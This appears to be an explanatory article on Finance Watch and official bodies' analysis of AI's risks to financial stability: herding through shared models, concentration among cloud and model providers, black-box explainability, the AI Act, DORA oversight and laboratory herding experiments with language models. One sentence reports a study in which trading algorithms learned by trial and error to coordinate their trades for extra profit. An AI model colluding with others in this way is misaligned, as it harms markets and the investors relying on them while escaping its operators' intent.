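# Finance Watch on AI and financial stability: herding, concentration and systemic risk

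## Finance Watch and the official warnings before 2025

Finance Watch is a non-profit association in Brussels that researches and lobbies on European Union financial regulation. In the summer of 2010, while the EU was rewriting its rules after the financial crisis, a cross-party group of 22 Members of the European Parliament was flooded with meeting requests from the financial industry. They worried that such one-sided lobbying would weaken the reforms, and in July they published a "Call for a Finance Watch", which nearly 200 politicians signed over the next five months. According to Finance Watch's *About us* page, some of the group then paid for a six-month study of whether such a body could work. The association registered under Belgian law in April 2011 and held its founding assembly that June.

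In 2024 Finance Watch counted 109 members in more than 20 EU countries, including consumer groups, trade unions, housing associations and individual experts. All members must show that they are independent of the financial industry. Finance Watch is funded mainly by EU project funding and charitable foundations. Two of its five fields of work are relevant here: financial stability and supervision, and digital finance. As an advocacy group, it has no supervisory powers and cannot demand data from banks or funds.

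Finance Watch worried about automated trading long before it worried about AI. In *Investing not betting*, a position paper on EU trading rules, Lallemand (2012) argued that high-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within milliseconds, make price swings worse and could spread a shock from one market to the next. He wanted regulators to receive the traders' code. His argument only partly resembles the later one about AI. His main complaints were that fast traders drain liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) and have privileged access to exchanges. His point about uniform behaviour concerned commodity index funds, which he said all followed one trading pattern.

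### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system until it can no longer serve the economy. If a fund loses half its clients' savings but other funds, banks and payment systems carry on as before, the loss is not systemic. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the financial system for the G20, similarly defines financial stability in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as the system's capacity to withstand shocks without disruptions severe enough to hurt the real economy.

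The FSB also distinguishes a shock from a vulnerability, which is a build-up of imbalances that a shock can turn into a disruption. Most of the official concern about AI is about vulnerabilities. Widespread use of AI could make ordinary bad news do more damage to the financial system than it used to, even if no AI model starts a crisis.

*The rise of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) article by Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), includes a box on cyber risk that describes two ways trouble can become systemic. Either something hits many institutions at once, for instance because they all use the same program or supplier, or an incident at one institution spreads to others through financial links, operational links or a loss of confidence. The box is about cyberattacks, but the distinction also applies quite well to AI models.

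### How herding works

Herding means that many firms buy or sell the same things at the same time. It happened before computers, but AI might add model uniformity, which means that many firms use the same or similar models, or models that learned from the same data.

The FSB gives four reasons why competitors could end up with the same model. Firms copy each other's choices. Some outside models improve as more customers use them, which attracts more customers. Only a few models and data sources may be good enough for the job. And model makers often keep their training data secret, so two firms can depend on the same source without knowing it. A firm that deliberately picks a different supplier from its rivals may therefore gain much less diversity than it thinks.

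When a signal arrives, such as an unexpectedly high inflation figure, similar models with similar training make similar predictions from it, and the firms that follow them sell the same bond. Each sale may be sensible on its own, but together they exceed demand at the current price, so the price falls. Models that track prices then detect weakness, funds with loss limits have to cut their holdings, and investors who bought with borrowed money have to find cash for their lenders. This leads to a second round of selling, when many of the willing buyers have already bought in the first.

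A hypothetical example isolates the effect of uniformity. Ten funds each hold €1bn of the same bond, and each fund's model signals it to sell everything on one day in ten, so average sales are €1bn a day. If the models are independent, the chance that all ten funds sell on the same day is one-tenth to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. At 250 trading days a year, that is one such day in 40 million years. If all ten funds use one model, average sales are still €1bn a day, but the funds sell nothing on nine days out of ten and the whole €10bn on the tenth.

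The case in between, where five of the funds share a model and the other five do not, is perhaps the most instructive:

| | All ten independent | Five share one model | All ten share one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily sales | €1bn | €1bn | €1bn |
| Days with no sales | 35% | 53% | 90% |
| Days with sales of €5bn or more | 0.16% | 10% | 10% |
| Days when all €10bn goes on sale | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |

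Sharing among half the funds is enough to increase the frequency of a €5bn sale from about once in 600 days to once every two weeks. Average sales are the same in all three columns, so monitoring them alone would not reveal this change.

The same point holds for weaker resemblance. Write *n* for the number of funds, *p* for each fund's daily chance of selling and ρ for the correlation between any two funds' signals (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical). The standard deviation of daily sales, in billions of euros, is then

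$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

With ten funds and a one-in-ten chance, this comes to 0.95 for independent models and 3 for identical ones. A correlation of only 0.2 gives about 1.6. Because of the *n* − 1 in the formula, a given correlation has a larger effect as the number of funds grows.

The example leaves out most of what would decide whether a €10bn sale does any harm. It has no buyers, though in a deep market insurers and pension funds might take the whole amount at a slightly lower price. It also ignores differences in the funds' aims and data. A fund that has to track an index will keep the bond whatever its model predicts, and two firms that adapt the same model with their own data may get different signals from it. The one-in-ten chance is invented, and the example assumes that every fund has its €1bn back the next morning. But it also leaves out prices, and therefore the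 second round of selling, where much of the danger lies.

It also leaves out limits on trading, which can work. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a US share-index future fell more than 5% in the 13 minutes after a mutual fund's program began selling about $4.1bn of it. An automatic circuit breaker at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, the price steadied and a recovery began, according to the US regulators' findings, which Lallemand abridged in his paper. The FSB lists circuit breakers among the measures that could soften AI-driven correlation. It also warns about "kill switches", which firms use to turn off their own automated trading. If many firms use them at the same time, the market loses buyers as well as sellers.

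### Provider concentration

Even if the ten funds used ten different models, and so sold together only by chance, all ten models might run on one company's cloud computers. If that cloud service failed, no fund could price its holdings, place an order or check its risks. All ten firms would be in trouble at once, without any signal or wave of selling.

Provider concentration is the dependence of many firms on a few third-party providers that are hard to replace. A third-party provider is an outside company that supplies a financial firm with cloud computing, AI models, data or software. An error at a provider can disrupt many firms at once, just as an outage can. If many banks rely on one fraud-detection tool, a faulty update can leave them all unable to detect fraud on the same day, even if their loans and trades are very different. Using separate suppliers would not rule out herding if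 those suppliers had all trained their models on the same data.

According to the FSB, the severity of an outage would depend on how widely firms have adopted AI, how critical the service is to them and how easily they could switch to another. Losing the system that approves its payments would harm a bank much more than losing a tool for summarising documents. The FSB found in 2024 that some firms might already be using AI in core business, but it could not establish how central AI was there because representative data did not exist.

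Financial firms depend on technology companies at several layers of the AI supply chain. AI needs specialised chips, which few companies sell. Most financial firms rent computing power from a cloud company. Almost none can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they start from one that a technology company has already trained. Some technology companies supply more than one of these layers. A bank may also buy from a small specialist vendor that rents from the same big cloud company as everyone else, so counting the bank's suppliers can understate the concentration. The FSB thought some concentration hard to avoid, since these businesses get cheaper per customer as they grow, though good open models, rival chip makers and demand for specialised models would all tend to reduce it. A year later, the FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities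 in the financial sector* (2025) noted more competition in hardware, but also technology companies controlling more of the supply chain.

The two mechanisms are separate, but one can reinforce the other. Leitner and colleagues consider a financial system in which most institutions use the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that firms adapt to their own tasks. Decisions would then tend to share the same biases, and the institutions would depend more heavily on the suppliers, so both risks would rise.

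### The warnings of 2017 and 2024

Both ideas had appeared in official publications more than seven years before Finance Watch published its report on AI in finance in March 2025. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), published five years before ChatGPT was released, the FSB warned that if many high-frequency traders adopted a similar AI strategy, they might make large purchases or sales almost simultaneously and so increase volatility. If an important group of institutions relied on the same data and algorithms, a shock could hit them "as if it were a single node", even if the group comprised hundreds of legally independent firms. The FSB also noted that a strategy may be attractive because its returns are uncorrelated with those of other firms, but that they become correlated once enough firms use it.

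In 2017 the FSB warned that a few large technology firms might come to supply much of the AI in finance, possibly from beyond the reach of financial supervisors, and that the failure of one of them could have systemic effects. Its third concern was opacity. If firms trade on models they do not understand, neither they nor their supervisors can easily predict how those models will affect the market when they interact. The FSB also noted that many models of the time had been trained on data from a period of calm markets, and that machine learning finds correlations without establishing causes. A pattern learned in calm years may therefore not hold in a crisis, and users of an opaque model have little warning of this.

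The FSB described all this as preliminary, because data on the use of AI were largely unavailable. The only empirical finding it cited on uniformity came from another FSB group, which had looked at robo-advisers (automated investment advice services) and found no evidence that their algorithms or portfolios were converging.

By May 2024 generative AI had made the concern more specific. Leitner and colleagues treat AI as a filter through which investors gather and interpret information. If many investors use similar filters with the same built-in errors, their conclusions will be biased in the same direction, which may distort prices or cause herding or bubbles. They add that small investors could also begin to trade in step. As evidence of supplier concentration, they report that four companies had received just over half of the private money raised by large AI start-ups by the end of 2023.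 This is suggestive, but a start-up's share of investment does not measure its share of banks' business, and the ECB's market contacts were reporting that financial firms had only begun to deploy generative AI. The article acknowledges that discussion of AI's systemic consequences was still "largely based on conjecture".

The FSB returned to the subject in November 2024 and put more weight on what firms use AI for. Most large language models share one basic design, and many were trained at least partly on the same web pages, so there is reason to expect their outputs to be correlated. Correlations in markets could rise significantly if firms use such models to devise investment strategies or manage risk, but the effect is likely to be minimal if they use them to draft documents and look things up. This distinction seems the most useful point in the official warnings of the period because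 it turns a general fear into a question that can be answered, as the next round of surveys tried to do in 2025.

The FSB was also concerned about risks outside trading. Lenders and insurers with similar models could misjudge the same borrowers and risks. Companies were starting to use semi-automated services to manage their cash, and these could speed up a bank run if they moved deposits within moments of bad news. Programmers at many firms might come to depend on the same few AI coding tools, which would expose even firms that don't use AI for investment decisions to problems at those providers.

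Both times, the FSB also argued that AI could have the opposite effect. It could help funds build more distinctive strategies and help advisers fit portfolios to individual clients, which would make markets more diverse. It could also bring new kinds of investor into the market. The mechanism of herding does not rule this out. The effect depends on whether firms use AI to differ from their competitors or to catch up with them, and the FSB had little evidence on that. The figures national authorities held were irregular snapshots of narrow groups of institutions.

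The proposed remedies were correspondingly modest. The FSB, whose decisions are not binding, suggested that authorities look for ways to close the gaps in their data, check whether existing rules cover the risks and build their own expertise. Leitner and colleagues recommended close monitoring, with new regulation only if market failures appeared that current rules could not deal with.

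## The March 2025 report and its argument about black boxes

In early March 2025 Finance Watch published *Artificial intelligence in finance: how to trust a black box?* by its chief economist, Thierry Philipponnat, who had founded the organisation after about twenty years in banking and financial markets. A black box is a model whose outputs nobody can trace to understandable reasons.

A consumer-law blog's summary, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025), lists four concerns in the report. Black-box models make human oversight impossible. Consumers may face opaque credit checks, discriminatory lending and pricing, and misleading advice. Supervisors have trouble keeping up with the firms they supervise. Financial firms increasingly depend on unregulated systems from outside AI providers, and a handful of AI companies control critical models and infrastructure, creating systemic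 vulnerabilities. "Unregulated" needs some qualification, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered financial firms' technology risks and their critical technology providers since January 2025.

The fourth concern is the provider concentration that the FSB had described years earlier. Finance Watch did not mention herding or model uniformity in the summary or in the fuller statement of the argument it sent to the FSB in 2026, although it agreed there with the risks the FSB had identified. The warning that similar models could make firms trade alike comes from official bodies such as the FSB, while Finance Watch's own contribution is an argument about explanation.

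### From correlation to accountability

Finance Watch set out the reasoning most clearly in its reply to an FSB consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It first explains that AI models detect correlations in their training data and use them to make predictions. People can do this too, but they can also deduce, look for the most likely explanation of what they see, or rely on rules of thumb and intuition.

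The next premise is that financial regulation, and finance itself, depend on identifying causes in individual cases. On this view, a bank that refuses a loan should be able to say what about the applicant led to the refusal. It is not enough that similar applicants default more often on average. Finance Watch calls causation a precondition for accountability, responsibility and transparency, because people cannot answer for a decision if nobody can say what caused it.

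Finance Watch argues that AI outputs do not come with reasons of this kind. The outputs are "by definition" beyond human analysis, so the person assigned to oversee a model has no basis for stepping in. Customers, investors and regulators may then fail to detect errors, biases or systemic risks. Finance Watch concludes that the nature of AI conflicts with the principles of financial regulation.

The phrase "by definition" is too strong. In the same reply, Finance Watch calls for robust explainability requirements. If no AI output could ever be explained, these would amount to a ban on AI in finance, which Finance Watch does not propose. A more charitable reading is the weaker but much more defensible claim that firms do not explain their AI models well enough today and that the law should make them do better.

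### Finance was statistical before AI

The premise about causes does not fit the history of finance very well. Life insurers have priced policies from mortality tables for centuries. A table gives the share of 60-year-olds who will die within the year, but not which ones. A traditional credit scorecard awards points for income or a clean payment record because past borrowers with those features usually repaid. Banks measure market risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as one day in a hundred, and they often calculate it from past price movements. All three methods rely on patterns across many cases, and supervisors tolerated them long before machine learning.

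*The end of theory?* (Svetlova and Arnoldi, 2026) defends Finance Watch's position better than Finance Watch does. Drawing on interviews with 22 finance professionals, it argues that machine learning differs in kind from older financial models. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory describes unrealistic investors, but it contains a causal mechanism by which diversification can reduce risk, and a user can reason about when that mechanism might fail. A predictive machine-learning model contains only associations. One AI developer at a large investment bank said he knew of no role for traditional financial theory in his work and had never trained in finance. The study is exploratory, and the contrast works better for portfolio theory than for a scorecard or a mortality table, neither of which ever contained much theory.

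A scorecard is at least readable. It fits on a page, a refused applicant can learn which lines lowered her score, and a supervisor can object to a line. The loss of this readability seems a more serious criticism of AI than the loss of causal explanations.

But some AI models are interpretable by design. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the investment professionals' body CFA Institute, gives the examples of decision trees, linear regressions and rule-based systems. These may predict less accurately than deep learning, which passes data through many layers of calculation. Some firms accept the lower accuracy. A bank employee told Svetlova and Arnoldi that his division had tried to build AI models for credit decisions, abandoned them and ended up with rule-based ones. Kerbl (2025) thinks supervisors should emphasise explainability over short-term predictive performance.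 The paper was written for a workshop of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.

The black-box criticism therefore applies most strongly to deep learning and large language models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes both as often difficult to explain.

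### What the explanation methods explain

Explainability is the degree to which a person can be told why a model gave a particular output. For models whose workings nobody can read directly, firms use methods that produce an explanation after the model has given its output.

One of the most common, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs with a formula from game theory. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant and 30% for one particular woman. With only her income filled in, the prediction would be 14%, and with only her missed payments it would be 20%. Income therefore adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 points if it comes second. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

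$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(14-10)+(30-20)] = 7$$

The same calculation gives 13 points for the missed payments, and together they account for the 20 points between her and the average applicant.

Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one around a single case. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change that would have produced a different result. In Wilson's example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

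These methods work on investment models too. For Wilson's report, the researcher James Tait trained a model made up of many decision trees on 100 months of data on 218 stocks. SHAP showed that a high share price relative to a company's book value typically raised the predicted monthly return. A second method, which varies one input while holding the others constant, showed that enterprise value (roughly, the market value of a company's shares plus its net debt) made no difference to the predictions. A fund manager could use both findings to question the model.

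The explanations can be wrong, however. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that an explanation can misrepresent the model's actual decision or change drastically after a small change in the data. It may also fail to hold for a broader population, and there is no ground truth to check it against. Wilson adds that two methods can explain the same decision differently, so a provider could choose the one that hides a bias.

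Correlated inputs cause a further problem. If most applicants with low incomes also miss payments, there is no single right way to divide the 20 points between income and missed payments. Aura Causal Systems told the FSB that inputs in financial data are almost always correlated, though the company has an interest in the matter because it argues for models built on explicit causes.

Even an accurate explanation may leave out the cause. Several of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees believed they had dealt with explainability, but Svetlova and Arnoldi argue that the usual tools still rely on correlations. One interviewee described credit models that give "length of employment" as a factor. A refused applicant cannot tell from this whether she has been in her job too long or not long enough. The lender could fix that ambiguity by disclosing more, since SHAP shows the direction of an effect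 as well as its size.

The missing cause is harder to supply. *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?*, an essay from a doctoral network on digital finance, uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association (what tends to go with what), intervention (what would happen if somebody changed something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). It argues that after-the-fact methods explain associations to people who need to know about interventions or counterfactuals, and proposes building models that are explanatory from the start.

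Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the cause of a refusal with the cause of a default. A reliable counterfactual explanation can show that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more, but not that the extra income would have made the applicant more likely to repay. Knowing why the model refused is probably enough to hold a bank to account for one refusal, because a court or supervisor can judge whether income was a fair ground. The causes of default matter more when the economy changes and an old correlation may stop holding.

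People can also be held responsible for models they cannot explain. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) start from the same black-box problem as Philipponnat but put human responsibility at the centre of the solution. In an earlier post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020), they proposed building on the rules that make senior managers personally responsible, which many countries strengthened after the financial crisis. A manager can answer for the decision to use a model, the limits placed on it and the losses without being able to explain each output.

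In May 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for EU banks, was meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee processes increasingly handled by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). The meetings suggest that the EBA considers intervention possible but does not take good oversight for granted.

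Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a position between Finance Watch's and the industry's. They would consider allowing models with limited explainability if the models perform better and firms put safeguards in place. Where a model helps set the capital a bank must hold against losses, regulators could restrict the model to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever its results.

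### Opacity and the financial system

A bank that cannot explain its credit model may lose money or treat customers unfairly without noticing, but that alone is not a systemic problem. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026), an account of a panel discussion among officials and industry, lists black-box behaviour under technology risks and the amplification of market-wide risks in a separate category.

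Readable models can herd too. Kerbl cites the US stock market crash of 1987, in which portfolio insurance contributed to the largest one-day fall in the market's history. Portfolio insurance was a simple strategy of selling as prices fell. Anyone could explain why a given fund was selling, but this did not reduce the number of sellers. In the earlier example of ten funds, readable copies of one model would produce the same €10bn sale as unreadable ones.

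Opacity adds to systemic risk by making shared behaviour and shared flaws harder to detect. A supervisor can compare two funds' written rules and find that both would sell on the same inflation figure, but could not learn this by reading two neural networks. The danger also exists outside trading. If many banks share a flawed credit model, the harder the model is to understand, the later they are likely to find the flaw.

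Official bodies have since given this link more weight. *AI and systemic risk* (2025), by the ESRB's scientific advisers, ranks the difficulty of monitoring complex systems first among the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, ahead of provider concentration and model uniformity. In 2025 the FSB also named lack of transparency and limited data among the reasons these vulnerabilities are hard to monitor. The advisers' ranking is a judgement, but it supports Finance Watch's choice of opacity as its main theme.

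Supervisors could detect uniformity without an explanation for every output. They could present the same hypothetical shock to many firms' models and count how many would sell, even if all the models remained black boxes. A perfect explanation of one fund's sale would not show what other funds would do.

### The three recommendations and the AI Act

Philipponnat's report makes three recommendations, according to the *Artificial intelligence in financial services* summary:

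1. Extend the AI Act to all financial services.
2. Create a liability regime that makes providers of AI-powered services answer for damage caused by an AI system's output.
3. Review financial regulation for gaps, so that adequate rules cover every AI-driven activity.

Table.Media's *Finance Watch* (2025) reported the same demands and linked them to harmful, uncontrolled AI decisions that could threaten both consumers and financial stability.

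The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Almada (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, explains that lawmakers assessed in advance the risks of various kinds of AI and attached requirements to each, drawing on EU product safety law. The strictest duties fall on uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Norwood (2026), in *Financial inclusion and consumer rights in an AI world*, a presentation for Finance Watch, points out that the list contains only two uses in finance:

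- creditworthiness checks for personal loans and mortgages
- risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance

Models for trading and portfolio management therefore fall outside the high-risk list, as do automated investment advice and the pricing of car and home insurance. Yet Eurofi's *AI Act key measures and implications for financial services* (2024) lists trading among AI's main uses in finance. According to figures Norwood quotes from the EU's insurance supervisor, half of non-life insurers use AI, compared with 24% of life insurers.

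Trading models are still subject to the law. BETTER FINANCE (2024), which represents individual investors, notes that AI systems must already comply with EU rules on investment services and market abuse, although it wants more clarity about uses outside the AI Act's high-risk list. In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2025), writing as head of the French banking and insurance supervisor, similarly describes the Act as a supplement to existing financial rules.

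Extending the list would do less for stability than for consumers. Norwood names four duties for high-risk systems: risk management, good and unbiased data, record-keeping and human oversight. After a crash, records could help a supervisor reconstruct what happened. But none of the four duties concerns how many firms use the same model or what would happen if a shared provider failed. Only one of Philipponnat's recommendations, the review of gaps, could lead directly to rules on those matters.

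The liability proposal fits awkwardly with the argument about causation. Norwood would reverse the burden of proof in favour of the individual claimant because claimants cannot see why an AI system produced its output. This seems a sensible response to opacity, but it also implies that the law can hold a firm accountable without a full explanation. The proposal offers limited protection against systemic risk, since a provider whose error hits hundreds of banks at once may be unable to compensate them.

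In July 2025 Finance Watch published a second report, on consumers. According to MLex's *Don’t delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025), Finance Watch asked the EU to classify AI in all retail financial services as high-risk, add rules for risks particular to finance and harmonise liability for AI. It also called for clearer rules on data and stronger rights to human intervention, according to a summary by ABBL, Luxembourg's bankers' association.

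In September 2024 the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, answered a European Commission consultation on AI in finance. It saw no added benefit in further financial regulation for AI, which Philipponnat later called for. AFME (2024) argued that many AI risks are not new and that its members' existing controls already address them. Many of these controls follow the "three lines of defence": the business unit that uses a system manages its risks, a separate risk department checks the unit, and internal auditors check both.

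Banks' long experience of testing statistical models such as scorecards and VaR supports AFME on the first point. It is less certain that banks understand the newer models. In a 2024 Bank of England survey cited by Svetlova and Arnoldi, only 34% of financial firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, and 46% reported a partial one. AFME's answer also works better for risks inside a bank than for risks between banks. A bank can test its own model and prepare for the loss of its own supplier, but it cannot find out how many competitors use the same model or would need the same replacement supplier on the same day.

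## What regulators and researchers measured in 2025

A regulator can more easily find out how widely firms use AI than a single bank can. In February 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a count of the investment funds that say they use AI.

### AI in investment funds

For *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), ESMA searched 825,000 prospectuses, factsheets and similar documents from 44,000 current and past funds for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages. Staff then read the matches to separate funds that use AI to invest from funds that only invest in AI companies. They found 145 funds that use AI to invest. The number on the market rose from 57 at the start of 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in early 2024. Together these funds managed just over €13bn, about 0.1% of the assets in UCITS, the standard EU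 fund for the general public.

Herding risk depends on how much AI drives trading decisions. ESMA judged AI to be the main driver of investment decisions in only about 30% of the funds. These held 5% of the group's assets, or roughly €0.7bn, which is less than each of the ten hypothetical funds held in the earlier herding example. Only one fund mentioned using generative AI.

Funds certainly use AI more widely than their documents show. The documents describe a strategy and seldom mention the tools analysts use, and some managers have used machine learning for years without advertising it as AI. ESMA cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 54% of asset managers worldwide used AI in their strategies or research, though only 14% considered it a key part of the investment process. The documents also barely cover alternative funds, which include hedge funds. ESMA and national regulators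 therefore ran a voluntary survey in summer 2025 and planned to publish it in February 2026, according to slides from the French asset managers' association AFG (2026).

ESMA also measured the weight of 83 companies, each of which appears in at least two of seven AI-themed stock indices, in the portfolios of 10,370 EU equity funds. In actively managed funds, that weight rose from 9% at the beginning of 2023 to 14% in June 2024. By then, a tenth of all the funds had more than 27.5% of their money in these companies.

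Bad news about AI would therefore hurt many funds at once, but the figures do not show that AI makes funds trade alike. They cover equity funds whether or not those funds use AI, and ESMA did not compare the portfolios of those that do. EU funds owned about 2% of the companies' total market value throughout, so rising share prices probably explain most of the increase.

### Experiments on herding

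Few AI-run funds exist to observe, so some researchers have run laboratory experiments instead. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with large language models.

In the experiment, eight traders take turns to buy or sell one unit of an asset, or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. After each trade a computer resets the price to the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. If *q* is the probability that the asset is worth 100, the price is 100*q*, and a trader with a good hint should value the asset at

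$$100\cdot\frac{0.7q}{0.7q+0.3(1-q)}$$

The price starts at 50, and two purchases in a row take it to about 84.5. A good hint now makes the asset worth 92.7 to the next trader, who should buy. A bad hint makes it worth 70, so she should sell. In this version, traders should always follow their hints rather than copy the crowd.

Hansen and Lee ran the game with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results. The models followed their hints in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the few cases where they ignored a hint altogether, they traded against the crowd.

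The models' explanations show that this was partly a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of them, the models valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, ignoring what earlier trades had revealed. At a price of 84.5, a trader who reasons this way sells even after a good hint.

In a second version, the price reacts slowly because the computer sets it as if there were probably no news, although the traders know there is. Copying earlier traders can then be profitable. The models still followed their own hints 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, although herding would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions. But once Hansen and Lee told them when herding was the best choice in theory, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. This seems more relevant to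 financial stability than the headline result, since any firm that uses AI to trade will try to make it profitable.

Another variation changed only the colours of the hints. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the models made outright errors in a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Such an error would be expensive for one fund, but ten funds using the same model would all make the same wrong trade.

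The experiment does not directly test the effects of traders sharing a model, which Hansen and Lee leave to future research. They define herding as ignoring one's own information to follow others. Each trader in the game also draws a separate hint, whereas in a real market many funds would react to the same news. The game has no borrowing or loss limits, so it cannot produce a second round of forced selling. The results offer fairly good evidence that the language models of 2024 and early 2025 did not imitate a crowd unprompted, but almost none about what happens when many firms use the same model.

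Results from other experiments differ. Hansen and Lee cite one in which language models priced assets close to their fundamental value, and another in which trading algorithms learned by trial and error to coordinate their trades for extra profit. Researchers interviewed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) also warned that groups of AIs can produce bad outcomes even if each one behaves well alone.

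Evidence from real markets is even scarcer. The FSB mentions a working paper that found ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. Perhaps enough investors use ChatGPT for its outages to affect the market, but that does not mean it leads them to make the same trades.

### Faster crises

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will probably make crises more intense because it responds to shocks quickly. Suppose several banks have lent to a firm that may be in trouble. They do best to keep lending if the trouble is temporary, but if it is serious, the first to withdraw lose the least. Bankers might take days to decide, which gives a central bank time to arrange emergency loans. AI systems could reach the same decision in minutes, and one bank's withdrawal would signal the others to follow.

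Authorities could use AI to respond faster. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), the full report by the ESRB's scientific advisers, cites Danielsson and Uthemann in suggesting that central banks may need faster lending facilities, perhaps managed by AI. But Danielsson and Uthemann, in earlier work with a colleague, described AI as well suited to risks with plenty of data, many repeated events and simple objectives. Financial crises are rare and differ from one another, and authorities often have to settle their objectives as events unfold. Traders might also learn how an official AI system reacts and position themselves to profit from it.

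This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet observed such a crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that flash crashes, the nearest precedent, have so far done limited damage because prices quickly recovered. They worry that AI could bring similar speed to parts of the financial system beyond high-frequency trading.

### The AI supply chain

The FSB's October 2025 report divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers:

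| Layer | What it provides | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | The highest of the five |
| Cloud | Rented computing power | High, with a few global companies |
| Training data | Text, images and other material | Favours companies that already have many users |
| Foundation models | General-purpose models ready for adaptation | Tends to be high, though open models make entry easier |
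| Applications | Tools for staff and customers | Varies by use |

The report's only market-share figures come from a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, so it has no worldwide shares for finance. The three largest cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The top three model providers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Outside companies had implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17%.

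The figure for models counts mentions, so a chatbot that answers questions about holiday leave counts as much as a fraud detector. The UK firms rated only 16% of the uses implemented by outsiders as highly material. Outsiders implemented 33% of all uses, so about one AI use in twenty was both external and highly material. Dependence on outsiders was rising fast in 2024, but mostly for uses where an outage would do little harm.

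The FSB calls a service critical if its failure could seriously harm a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. The indicators it proposes include:

- **Criticality:** registers of critical AI services, the number of critical applications from outside providers, and the AI services listed in firms' plans for surviving or winding down in a crisis.
- **Substitutability:** the price and performance of rival services, the cost and time of switching, the number of competitive providers, and the number of firms that use vertically integrated AI systems.

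Public rankings already compare the price and performance of models. Switching time is probably the most important of these indicators, because an equally good model is little help in an outage if the bank needs three months to test it. It is also among the hardest to measure. The FSB found that few authorities assess criticality, and that those that do tend to rely on firms' own judgement. There was little sign that any had examined substitutability in depth.

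### Oversight under DORA

In the EU, DORA gives financial authorities some direct power over technology companies. On 18 November 2025 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities, designated 19 technology providers as critical. They began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then considered systemic relevance, substitutability, concentration and the range of services, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

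Each critical provider has a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Under DORA, the Lead Overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. It can penalise a provider that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, but it cannot force a provider to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the provider's service.

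The 19 designated providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer AI models, so some model suppliers are covered. Specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to be on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the designated companies as providers of cloud services, data centres, networks and finance-specific technology, with no separate category for AI developers.

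The method of selection may also miss some dependence on models. A bank that uses one developer's model through another company's cloud has its main contract with the cloud company. A bank can also download an open model without signing any contract. Pre-trained models often involve no formal contractual relationship, according to the FSB, so a register of contracts is a poor way to find them.

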